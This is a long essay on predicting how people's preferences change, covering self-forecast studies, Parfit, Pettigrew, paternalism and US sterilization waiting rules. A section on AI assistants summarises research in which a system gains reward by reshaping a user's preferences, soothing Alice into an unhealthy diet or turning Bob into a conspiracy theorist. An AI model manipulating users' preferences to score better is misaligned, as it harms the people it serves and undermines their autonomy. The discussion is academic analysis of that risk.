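ConsumerSim also used the news published before each later survey, including news of the election and the fall in share prices, along with each person's answers from September. Some of its predictions were therefore about how someone would react to events that had already happened, rather than forecasts in the ordinary sense. A participant asked in September to forecast her own later confidence would have had to guess who would win the election.

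Lin and colleagues report no self-forecasts, so their study doesn't show whether the participants could have done better. It also concerns confidence in the economy, which may change over eight weeks for different reasons than a taste for adventure does over ten years.

The contrast between groups and individuals probably applies more generally. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained language models to forecast how demographic groups in China and the United States would answer the next round of a values survey. They defined a group's answer as the one most of its members chose, which can hide changes in individuals. A model that forecasts the values of middle-aged women with degrees may not help one of those women predict her own.

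### People's forecasts against their records

Researchers have directly compared self-forecasts with records of past behavior as predictors, though without language models. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) analyzed 29,403 interviews in which Americans said whether they would vote in a coming election, and checked public records to see who had voted. The table shows how much of the variation in turnout each kind of information explained, on a scale similar to R². All the statistical models also used age and gender.

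| Election | Own forecast | Voting record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, president | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 2009, New Jersey | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 2011, Wisconsin recall | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

In all three elections, people's records predicted whether they would vote better than their own forecasts did. More than half of the 201 people who said they would not vote in 2008 did vote. Some of them may have said no to end the phone call, and campaigns may have persuaded others to vote after the interview. Self-forecasts still added information, because combining them with the records always gave the best predictions.

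Reminding people of their past behavior didn't make their predictions more accurate. In Wisconsin, the researchers asked half the participants whether they had voted in a similar election that April before asking whether they would vote in the next one. About 80% of them remembered correctly, but this group predicted its own turnout correctly 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for people who made the prediction first. Like the gym members who learned how often they had gone, they made little use of what they knew about their past.

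*Predicting Re-Employment* (Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024) compared unemployed people's own forecasts of whether they would find work within six months with forecasts from their caseworkers and from a machine-learning model trained on administrative records. The unemployed people's forecasts sometimes contained information that the model had missed. The caseworkers' forecasts did too, but to a lesser extent.

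These results and the Dutch study of births suggest that records are most useful when the behavior is frequent and the circumstances stay similar. Someone who has voted in every recent election will probably vote in the next one, whatever she says on the phone. Records are less useful for predicting a new decision, such as whether to have a first child. The nurse's bank statements may predict her saving better than she can, but they contain little about how she will like living on an island that is new to her.

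No published study seems to have compared people's forecasts of how they will change with forecasts by a 2026 language model. The closest studies used models that are no longer the strongest available: base models of up to 70 billion parameters for *Americans' Changing Lives*, small or older commercial models for the Dutch panel, and GPT-6 Luna for consumer confidence. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well today's best models would do. The lack of self-forecasts is a bigger problem, which using a stronger model wouldn't fix.

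### A decisive experiment

For a decisive experiment, researchers could recruit adults from an existing panel who already have years of survey answers on file. On the same day, participants would answer questions about their preferences, feelings, values and behavior, give a long interview, and forecast how they would answer the questions in two years and in ten. The researchers would then compare five forecasts.

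| Forecast | What it uses |
|---|---|
| No change | Her present answers |
| Statistical | Her present answers, her age and how similar people changed in earlier surveys |
| Her own | Whatever she knows about herself |
| Language model | Her present answers, survey history and interview |
| Language model with her forecast | The same, plus her own forecast |

Comparing her forecast with the language model's would answer the question directly. The statistical forecast is the baseline that both need to beat, because it accounts for how extreme answers tend to move back towards the average. The last forecast would show whether she knows something about her future that can't be predicted from everything else she has said.

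About 3,000 people would need to complete the study. If two forecasts each correlate weakly with actual change and are unrelated to each other, the standard error of the difference between their correlations is roughly √(2/n), where n is the number of people. With 1,034 people, as in the consumer confidence panel, that is 0.044. With 3,000 it is 0.026, which is small enough to detect a difference of about 0.07 most of the time. The researchers would have to recruit many more, since nearly half of the confidence panel dropped out within eight weeks.

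Following participants for two years would give an early result, while following them for ten would match the nurse's contract and the studies of the end-of-history illusion. After ten years the language model would be long out of date, but the researchers could not replace it with a newer one, because the newer model's training data would include events from the intervening years. They would have to seal every forecast at the start, and could recruit new participants every two years to test newer models.

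Forecasts should be probabilities, which would answer Ellenberg's objection that a single best guess can hide the change a person expects. *Change My View?* (2026) uses probabilities to predict whether people will change their opinions after an online argument. A language model rates the likelihood from 1 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating into a probability. They then compare its squared error with the squared error of a forecast based on how often people change their minds overall. The same score would work for people's own forecasts.

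A study comparing people's forecasts with a machine's should hide the machine's forecasts from participants, because *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that AI predictions can change what people choose. It should also include a separate group that makes no forecasts, as Loewenstein and Schkade recommend, to show whether making a forecast changes people's later answers.

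To correct for noise, everyone would answer the questions twice at the start, two weeks apart, and twice at each follow-up. The forecasters would use only the first set of answers, and the researchers would measure change from the second set. Forecasters would then get no credit for predicting a drop in someone's answers that happened only because she was in an unusually good mood on the first day.

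Researchers could also use the repeated answers to estimate how well a perfect forecast could do. Half the variance of the difference between two answers given two weeks apart estimates the noise variance in one answer. Suppose true changes and the noise in each answer both have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers measure change from one early answer to the average of two later ones, the measured changes have a variance of 1 + 1 + ½, or 2.5. Even a perfect forecast would then correlate with measured change at only √(1/2.5), or about 0.63. A forecast that correlated with measured change at 0.20 would correlate with true change at about 0.32.

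The language model's answers need a similar check. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people surveyed twice, ten days apart, moved to the opposite side of a scale's midpoint on 8.1% of questions. Several kinds of persona running on a Qwen model did so on 14.9% to 18.1% of questions when the researchers asked them twice, although nothing about the personas had changed in between. Most personas running on a Gemma model switched less often than people did. Averaging many answers from the model would remove most of this noise.

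Researchers could run a rougher test now with MIDUS, whose participants forecast their life satisfaction years ahead. They could give a language model each participant's survey answers up to the time of the forecast, then compare the accuracy of its prediction with that of the participant's own. The model would have an unfair advantage, because its training data cover what happened to the country in the years being forecast. If the participants were still more accurate, that would be strong evidence in their favor. Greater accuracy from the model would mean less, since it could beat their forecasts just by repeating the life satisfaction ratings they gave when they made them.

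## What forecasting errors do to the authority of a present wish

Suppose the nurse asks a friend to help her fill in the island contract, and the friend thinks she will hate it there. The friend still has two reasons to help. First, the nurse probably knows better than anyone else what would suit her. A wish has evidential authority to the extent that it is a good guide to what will be good for the person. Second, it is her life, so the choice is hers even if she is wrong. A wish has decisional authority to the extent that the matter is the person's to decide.

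When the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses interfering with people for their own good, he mentions both a person's claim to decide and the evidence about what is best for them. He imagines someone objecting "that is my affair", and he also points out that other people find it harder to know which of our choices are mistakes.

Forecasting errors weaken evidential authority, and how much they weaken it depends on what other forecasts there are. Suppose, as before, that the nurse's forecasts of her own enjoyment typically miss by 25 points out of 100, while the average rating of three colleagues misses by about 17. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best estimate weights each by one over its average squared error. The nurse's own forecast then gets

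(1/25²) ÷ (1/25² + 1/17²),

or about 32% of the weight. Her friend should rely more on the colleagues than on her when guessing how much she will enjoy the island. But nobody would conclude that the colleagues have two-thirds of the right to sign her contract.

Errors do affect decisional authority, because a person may not have decided on the outcome they will get. In an example of Parfit's, someone drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. He has decided to drink the wine but not to be poisoned, and anyone who knows about the poison should tell him. Likewise, if the nurse's forecast is mistaken, her friend has a reason to tell her so. This doesn't settle whether the mistake could ever justify stopping her.

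### What a wish rests on

How much a forecasting error matters also depends on why the person wants the thing. Suppose the nurse wants the cottage on the cliff because she expects to enjoy the view every morning. Parfit notes that many wishes of this kind depend on the person still having them when the time comes. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, for example, only if he still feels like it then. If a former tenant says she stopped noticing the view after a month but never got used to the wind, the nurse has less reason to want the cottage by her own standards.

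Other wishes express a standing value. Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to save Venice, and wanting the city saved even if he later stops caring about it. Proof that he will lose interest at 75 would not undermine this wish, because the wish never depended on a forecast of his feelings. The proof might change how he acts, for instance by giving him a reason to donate a lump sum now.

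A standing value may still stop giving a person reasons to act once she gives it up. Parfit writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would later still want to be one. He never came to think poetry less worthwhile, but he thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

A third reason for a wish is that the person expects a lapse. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. He could install an app that logs him off. His wish for the app depends on forecasting both that he will lapse and that he will return to his earlier preference. If he were always glad afterwards that he had stayed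 for thirty, he would have less reason to call it a lapse.

Suppose five minutes online is worth 10 to him, staying off is worth 6, thirty minutes is worth 2, and the app costs 1. Let p be the chance that he would log off unaided. Logging on is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, without the app and 9 with it, so the app is the better choice unless p is above 0.875. If he thinks p is 0.95, he expects 9.6 without the app and doesn't install it. If p is really 0.3, he gets only 4.4 on average, less than if he had stayed off. Someone who underestimates his own present bias will therefore tend to ask for too little protection. Asking for protection may still be a mistake, as the gym members' contracts showed.

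| Why the person wants it | Example | What would undermine the wish |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to enjoy it | The cottage on the cliff | Evidence that she won't |
| She values it whatever she later feels | Saving Venice | A reason to think it isn't worth valuing |
| She expects a lapse | The app | Evidence that she won't lapse, or that the change will last |

People often have both kinds of reason for a wish. The nurse may want the job because she expects to enjoy the island and because it has no other nurse. Her friend could find out which matters more by asking whether she would still go if she knew she would be unhappy there.

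### Experiences that change the person who judges them

The nurse can at least visit the island before she signs, but the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) writes about choices that allow no preview. In one of her thought experiments, someone can become a vampire and wants to know what it is like. A friend explains that she can find out only by becoming one.

*Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. In an epistemic transformation, she learns what something is like, as when she first tastes durian, a strong-smelling fruit. In a personal transformation, her core preferences or values change. Becoming a parent is the standard example of an experience that does both.

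Epistemic transformation is a more radical forecasting problem than the impact bias. Someone with an impact bias exaggerates a feeling she can roughly imagine, but Paul argues that someone facing an epistemic transformation has no basis for imagining the feeling. Other people's reports are an obvious remedy. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally about it by relying on what others tell her. The success of surrogation in the speed-dating experiment gives this some support, but a speed date lasts only five minutes and doesn't change what the woman values.

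Deciding whether to undergo a change that would alter one's values would remain difficult even with a perfect forecast. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to become a vampire. Every vampire reports being delighted, and she knows that she would be too. But these reports come from people who have acquired a vampire's values. If she now thinks that drinking blood is vile, she still has to decide how much her later approval of it should count.

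### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of how much each self values it. In his example, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She would now find police work too conformist, but she expects that doing it would lead her to value conformity more. Life as a police officer is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the officer she would become. Life as a conservation officer is worth 6 to all of them. If her future self has a weight of w, the police job is worth

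2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 only if w is above 1/4.

The 18 in this calculation is a forecast, so Aneri could be wrong about it. Suppose w is 0.3, which makes the police job worth 6.8 and the better choice. If she has projection bias with an α of 0.4, she will predict a future value of 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 2, or 11.6, instead of 18. The job will then seem worth only about 4.9, and she will turn it down. A better forecast would correct this mistake, but no forecast can settle her disagreement with a friend who thinks w should be 0.2, which makes the police job worth only 5.2.

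Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the person's present ones. Another of his characters, Fernando, can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. If his older self's weight depended only on distance in time, a strong enough objection from that self would always outweigh what Fernando wants now. Pettigrew thinks this would be wrong, and on his proposal the older self counts for less as his values become more extreme. The same rule weakens the case for learning to accept oppression instead of fighting it, which a method that gave full weight to a person's later, more contented self might favor.

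However, the rule favors present values whether or not they deserve it. A man who will outgrow a prejudice would have to give his later self less weight for having outgrown it. The method also needs a common scale for comparing how much different selves value things. If parenthood can change what "extremely happy" means to someone, becoming a police officer might change what Aneri means by 18.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

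People facing a hard choice often ask themselves which option they will be glad they took. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that this can lead them astray even when they predict their gladness correctly and that gladness would be reasonable. In one of her main examples, a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows that if she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. She is right, but this is still a bad reason to have a baby at fourteen. Her later gladness will be reasonable because she will love that particular child, and she doesn't love the child yet. The same reasoning would also support waiting, since she would love a child born later just as much.

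Harman accepts this kind of reasoning in some cases. If she works on a paper tonight instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow, because working was the better choice. Her gladness is then evidence that she chose well, but it doesn't make the choice right. She lists several things that can make this evidence unreliable, including misleading information, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

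She also considers whether one should instead choose whichever option would leave one *more* glad. This rule fails for a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be more glad of it than she would have been of deciding against it, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

Pettigrew argues that the reasoning, besides ignoring what the person wants now, makes the wrong comparison between her possible futures. He imagines choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, with no present preference, and knowing that he will be glad of whichever he reads. To illustrate with invented numbers, after the bleak novel he would rate having read it at 3 and having read the cheerful one at 1. After the cheerful novel, he would rate having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 5. He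 would be glad either way, because 3 exceeds 1 and 9 exceeds 5, but to choose between the novels he should compare 3 with 9.

Studies of regret have the same problem. In the Turnaway Study, few women regretted the outcome after five years, whether they had had an abortion or been turned away. Both groups may have reported their views accurately, but those views can't show which outcome was better for either group. So even an accurate forecast of low regret is weaker evidence for a choice that creates new attachments than for a choice like spending an evening working.

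### Distrusting one's later values

The nurse might fear that her future values will be worse than her present ones. Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects his socialist ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

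The Russian predicted his change of values correctly, so the dispute doesn't involve forecasting error. Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel bound by her promise because, to her, the young man who could have released her no longer exists. He contrasts this with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction impairs judgment. But the older Russian's judgment isn't impaired, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to disregard any later order. The troops should still obey him if he then orders a retreat.

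Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the argument undermines itself. If the older man is too different from the younger one to release his wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away land that the older man would inherit. The wife has also changed in twenty years, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her. The objection about the land seems right, though if the young man had already owned the estates and given them away, his older self would have no claim to them. A present wish has its clearest authority over what a person can do now. The nurse can give her savings to charity today, but a promise to hand over half her earnings at fifty is more questionable, even if she predicts her later wishes perfectly.

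Parfit also asks why a person should side with her present values. He answers that she can't give equal weight to values she accepts and values she thinks are worthless. If she believes she will be wiser at fifty, and can predict what she will then value, she has in effect already changed her mind. If she expects to be corrupted, she should stand by what she values now. Parfit finds neither assumption more likely in general, and he takes seriously the skeptical question of why she should think her present values are right.

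Research on self-forecasts can show that someone's values are likely to shift, but not whether the shift will be an improvement. It also gives people a reason to distrust their optimism about the change, since the students who expected their personalities to improve over a year hardly improved on average.

### When an assistant's forecast conflicts with a request

An AI assistant that tries to serve its user's preferences faces all these problems, and it can also change those preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In another version, the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her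 more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her worries, and she ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and allow it to change over time. They say a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. In their simplest example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but once it has changed him he scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step will gain by converting him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

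They compare eight possible goals for such a system and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The table shows five of them.

| Whose judgment the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It may turn her into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | It may do anything she will later approve of |
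| The person's at the start | It may lock in values she would have outgrown |
| The judgment she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that |
| Every version of the person she could become | It may have to do nothing |

Under the last of these goals, the system may act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out every other action the system could take in his case.

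Serving a person's initial judgment can make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. A system that kept serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the person's preferences and how they change, so better forecasts would not remove the difficulty. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each goal can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

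Influence also makes an assistant's forecasts harder to judge. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a diet, and 40 of them would give up if left alone. An assistant that predicts that all 100 will give up is right about 40. If it also keeps suggesting fast food and 90 give up, it is right about 90, without having any more information about them. To detect this effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people it left alone.

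Asking users afterwards whether they approve doesn't solve the problem. One proposed test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, is whether people are happy about the nudge once they know how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant man to adopt a child. The man comes to love the child and is glad of what the government did, so its methods pass the test. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued that such a person may approve only because the nudge changed his values. Pettigrew has since looked for a better test, based on his method of weighing different selves.

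Some conflicts are easier to resolve once the assistant knows why the user wants something. Suppose the nurse asks an assistant to draft a letter accepting the island job, and the assistant forecasts that she will want to leave within three years. If she wants the job because she expects to enjoy it, the forecast is directly relevant to her reason. The assistant should tell her about it and say how often such forecasts have been right. Their accuracy may be low, since language models have so far been poor at predicting how individuals will change. If she is going because the island has no other nurse, the forecast matters mainly because she would have to repay the money if she left. In both cases the decision is hers, and the assistant should write the best letter it can.

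Alice's case is harder because both instructions are hers. If she set the rule because she expected cravings, an assistant that gives in to the first one defeats her plan. If it refuses forever, it acts like the general's troops ignoring his order to retreat. When she sets the rule, Alice could require a day's notice to cancel it. A craving will usually pass within a day, but a considered change of mind will probably last. This works only if the assistant doesn't spend the day trying to persuade her either way.

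## Whether predictable errors justify overriding a choice

The nurse's friend can warn her about the island and still leave the choice to her. A doctor or a government can go further and refuse a request. The argument for refusing because people mispredict their future preferences and values has four premises.

1. People's self-forecasts go wrong in predictable ways.
2. These errors lead people to choices that harm them by their own standards.
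3. Someone else can predict better than they can.
4. Interfering prevents more harm than it causes.

This argument differs from older ones because it appeals to people's own standards. According to *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, a critical essay in Cato Unbound, earlier paternalists wanted people to live up to religious or moral ideals, while the new ones want to make people better off by their own judgment.

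### From error to harm

The evidence for predictable error is much stronger in some areas than in others. Gym members reliably overestimate how often they will go, but it is less clear that people underestimate how much their values will change. People can also err in opposite directions. Healthy people expect serious illness to be more miserable than patients report, while people who had recently lost a limb expected to recover faster than they did. A policy that corrected everyone for pessimism would make the second group's errors worse.

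People also correct for their own errors. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that many personal rules, such as never buying a car on a first visit to a dealer, serve this purpose. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), argue that a planner who doesn't know about these habits may correct a bias that people have already corrected. Suppose a shopper knows that excitement makes any car seem worth $2,000 more to her than it is, so she always subtracts $2,000. A $2,000 tax to offset her excitement would then lead her to turn down some cars she ought to buy.

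Rizzo and Whitman add that one bias may offset another. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, for example, that people who fail to foresee how well they would adapt to paralysis may take more care to avoid it, which helps if they also underestimate the risk. But the researchers see no reason to think that errors usually cancel out.

Showing that an error does harm requires deciding what the person really wants. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden objects that planners imagine a rational person inside each of us, whose consistent preferences are distorted by error. He sees no psychological evidence for such a person. Many of the Amsterdam office workers asked for fruit a week ahead but took a chocolate bar on the day. An official who wanted to give them what they truly preferred would have to decide which choice was the mistake, and the experiment doesn't show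 which one was.

Sugden's objection is strong for choices between snacks but weaker when someone is wrong about a fact. A woman who has her tubes tied believing that a surgeon can easily reverse it has made a mistake, whichever of her preferences we count.

### Whether anyone else knows better

Officials can often predict a group's behavior better than its members can. For example, anyone with a gym's card records can tell that members will go less often next month than they forecast. Predicting individuals is much harder, as researchers found when they tried to predict teenagers' lives from thousands of facts about them. Experts can also be wrong about groups. Most payday borrowers predicted their own borrowing correctly on average, which specialists in payday lending had not expected.

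Officials are subject to the same biases. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, cites the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that government decisions are especially likely to be wrong because lawmakers also lack individuals' incentive to choose well. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, adds that small changes in wording can produce very different choices, and that firms and lawyers spend heavily on shaping beliefs. Companies that can persuade customers may be able to persuade legislators too. The blog Overcoming Bias grants that a government "run by angels" should sometimes be paternalistic, but doubts that this tells us much about real governments.

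However, two people with the same bias don't necessarily make the same mistake at the same time. Projection bias depends on a person's present state, and a legislator drafting a law on car sales is not in the same state as a buyer in a showroom on the first warm day of spring. She can also look up how many buyers return their cars. But legislators sometimes act on strong emotions too, such as in the weeks after a scandal, and a law passed then may last for decades.

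### What a refusal costs

Suppose 100 young women ask to be sterilized and 20 of them would come to regret it, close to the rate that *Poststerilization regret* found among women aged 30 or younger. Let R be the harm of an operation that a woman regrets, and W the harm of refusing a woman who would not have regretted it. Refusing everyone prevents 20R and causes 80W, so it helps only if

20R > 80W,

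which means that a regretted operation must be more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For women over 30, about 6% of whom expressed regret, it would have to be about 16 times as bad.

A doctor who could tell which women were likely to regret the operation would do less damage. Suppose an interview flags 30 of the 100 women, and 12 of those 30 would have regrets. Refusing only these 30 prevents 12 regretted operations and causes 18 wrongful refusals, so it is justified if a regretted operation is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Of the 70 women the interview didn't flag, 8 would have regrets and 62 would not. Refusing them as well is justified only if a regretted operation is more than 7.75 times as bad (62/8).

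| Policy | Regretted operations | Wrongful refusals | Least harmful if R/W is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 20 | 0 | Below 1.5 |
| Refuse the 30 flagged women | 8 | 18 | Between 1.5 and 7.75 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 80 | Above 7.75 |

Nobody has measured this ratio. The interview is also invented, and a real one might stop working once women learned its purpose. If admitting to doubts leads to a refusal, women with doubts will keep quiet, and they would gain most from talking to a doctor.

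Another way to reduce the harm is to choose a milder measure than refusal. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) calls this approach asymmetric paternalism. By the definition quoted in Credit Slips' *Asymmetric Paternalism* (2008), such a regulation greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to those who are fully rational. If a share p of people would make an error, and the measure benefits each of them by B on average and harms everyone else by C, it does more good than harm when pB > (1 − p)C. With p at 0.2, B must be more than four times C, the same ratio as before. But C might now be an hour spent talking to a counselor instead of the loss of the operation, so even a small benefit could justify the measure.

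Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) similarly favors measures that leave every option open. For example, a clinic could book the counseling session automatically and let patients cancel it. Wright and Ginsburg, in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, dispute the claim that changing how regulators frame choices will make people better off. That is a fair challenge to any particular nudge, but a patient who can cancel by phone has little to lose if the nudge fails.

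### The right to make the mistake

If doctors could refuse a woman's request for sterilization just because the expected harm of regret outweighs the harm of refusing, the same reasoning would justify much worse things. Suppose 100 women do not want to be sterilized, but 90 of them would later be glad if doctors had done it anyway. Counting only outcomes, doctors should operate on all 100 unless a wrongful operation is more than nine times as bad as a missed one. Almost everyone would reject that, however good the forecast. Forcing an operation on someone is worse than declining to perform one, but in both cases counting only outcomes ignores the fact that the decision is about the woman's own body.

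In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce them. He allows someone to pull a stranger back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the stranger doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, a sane adult who knows the danger may cross.

Mill was more cautious about permanent commitments. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he made an exception to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future, without experience of it. He wanted the law to be wary of enforcing such commitments. This suits the nurse's contract, since a court could release her from it, but it wouldn't help someone who had already had an operation.

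The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the bridge example into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defends soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or briefly to find out whether it is. The more serious and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary he requires the choice to be.

The difficult question for soft paternalism is whether a forecasting error makes a choice nonvoluntary. If every such error did, hardly anyone would marry voluntarily, and soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism. A better test is whether the person lacks information that someone could give her. A 27-year-old who thinks sterilization is easily reversible lacks such information, and her doctor should correct her before operating. Another 27-year-old knows that about one woman in five who had the operation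 at her age came to regret it, and she wants it anyway. She may come to regret it too, but she doesn't lack any information that her doctor could give her.

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that respect for people's choices assumes they are more rational than they are, and that letting people defeat their own goals doesn't help them. She would ban cigarettes. She supports a ban only if the choice conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure is more efficient. Cigarettes are a good candidate because many smokers wish they could stop. A ban on voluntary sterilization for young women would probably fail her test, because most of the women it stopped would have been successfully pursuing their long-term goals.

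### The American sterilization rule

The United States has had a waiting period and a minimum age for federally funded sterilizations since the late 1970s, introduced in response to coercion. In 1973, a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the form with an X. The Office of Population Affairs' *Supporting Statement Part A for Information Collection Requirements* (2025) traces the rule to the Relf case and similar abuses. The current form, *Consent for Sterilization*, still opens with a notice that patients will not lose federal benefits if they refuse the operation.

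The main requirements remained in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*. The patient must be at least 21 when she consents, and the operation must take place between 30 and 180 days later. The wait can be as short as 72 hours after a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery, but in the case of a premature birth, she must have consented at least 30 days before her due date. States are keeping the wait too. The Oklahoma Health Care Authority (2025), for example, proposed dropping the consent form for non-elective sterilizations but keeping the form and the 30-day wait for elective ones.

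The rule is hardest on women who want the operation just after giving birth, when they are already in the hospital. A woman who gives birth at 40 weeks must have signed between about the 15th and the 35th week of her pregnancy. Consent signed at a 12-week appointment expires before the birth, and a woman who first sees a doctor at 37 weeks is too late to sign. The rule applies to women on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* suggests that it is one plausible reason why poorer women are less likely to get the operation.

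Godcharles and colleagues studied a Philadelphia hospital where 223 women asked to be sterilized after giving birth in the year to September 2017. Of these, 91 left without the operation, and only 19 of them are known to have had it within a year. Of the 91, 77% were on Medicaid, compared with 63% of the women who were sterilized before leaving. The study didn't report how many left without the operation because of the Medicaid consent form, but it cites several other studies in which a missing form was the most common reason. Other women left without it because no operating room was free, because they had medical problems or because they chose to wait.

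Evidence is mixed on how often women become pregnant again when they ask to be sterilized after giving birth but are not. In Philadelphia, about 7% of these women were pregnant again within a year, as were 6% of women who had never asked. The first group had only five pregnancies, so the true difference could be large in either direction. Thurman and Janecek (2010), in *One-year follow-up of women with unfulfilled postpartum sterilization requests*, studied women who gave birth at a hospital in San Antonio. HCPLive's *Illegal Immigrants and the Birth Control Barrier* reports that 47% of those whose requests were unfulfilled became pregnant within a year, compared with 22% of those who had not asked. Most of these women were undocumented immigrants with little access to later care, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

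The rule seems a poor way to prevent regret. It stops women who did not sign a form at the right time, and signing on time has more to do with prenatal care than with how they will feel at 40. If the women it stops are no more likely than others to have had regrets, the ratio for the young women in the example is still four, the same as if doctors had refused everyone. For older women it is still about 16, and the women who missed out in Philadelphia were 32 on average. The rule would do better if many women used the 30 days to change their minds, but these studies did not separate women who had reconsidered from those who had just missed out.

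Preventing coercion is a better justification. If a woman has to sign a consent form a month before a federally funded sterilization, a doctor can't pressure her into one during labor. The operations this prevents don't appear in any study of regret. The wait also fits Feinberg's theory, since it gives time to check that the choice is voluntary. But it applies equally to a woman under pressure and to one who has asked for the operation at every appointment. Letting the second woman waive the wait after a private conversation with someone independent of her doctor would keep most of the protection, if hospitals could be trusted to conduct that conversation properly.

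### Cooling-off periods and minimum ages

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel a purchase within a set time. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, and European Union law gives most online shoppers 14 days. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that such laws let buyers undo a purchase made in a passing mood and, if returns are costly for sellers, also discourage sellers from creating that mood.

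People seem to use these rights rarely. In a 2014 article, the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses covered by cooling-off rules, and most reported that few customers ever canceled. This may mean the law was working, either because buyers were satisfied or because sellers had stopped pressing them. But buyers may have forgotten about the right or put off using it. They may also have become more attached to their purchases than they expected, as the students did with the mugs. Loewenstein and colleagues think this attachment makes it cheaper for shops to offer free returns.

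The two kinds of delay therefore work differently. A customer who must wait three days before a sale is final, with the goods still in the shop, judges them without owning them, while one who takes them home and has three days to return them must give up something she already owns. The length of the delay also matters, because three days is long enough for the effect of a sales pitch to wear off but too short to outlast a two-week cold spell.

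A right to cancel is easy to defend under Camerer and colleagues' test because satisfied buyers can ignore it. A compulsory wait is harder to defend. Many American states impose one before a marriage or divorce takes effect, and Loewenstein and colleagues see these waits as protection against acting on a temporary feeling. The delay hardly affects a couple planning a wedding in June, but it may endanger a woman leaving a violent husband.

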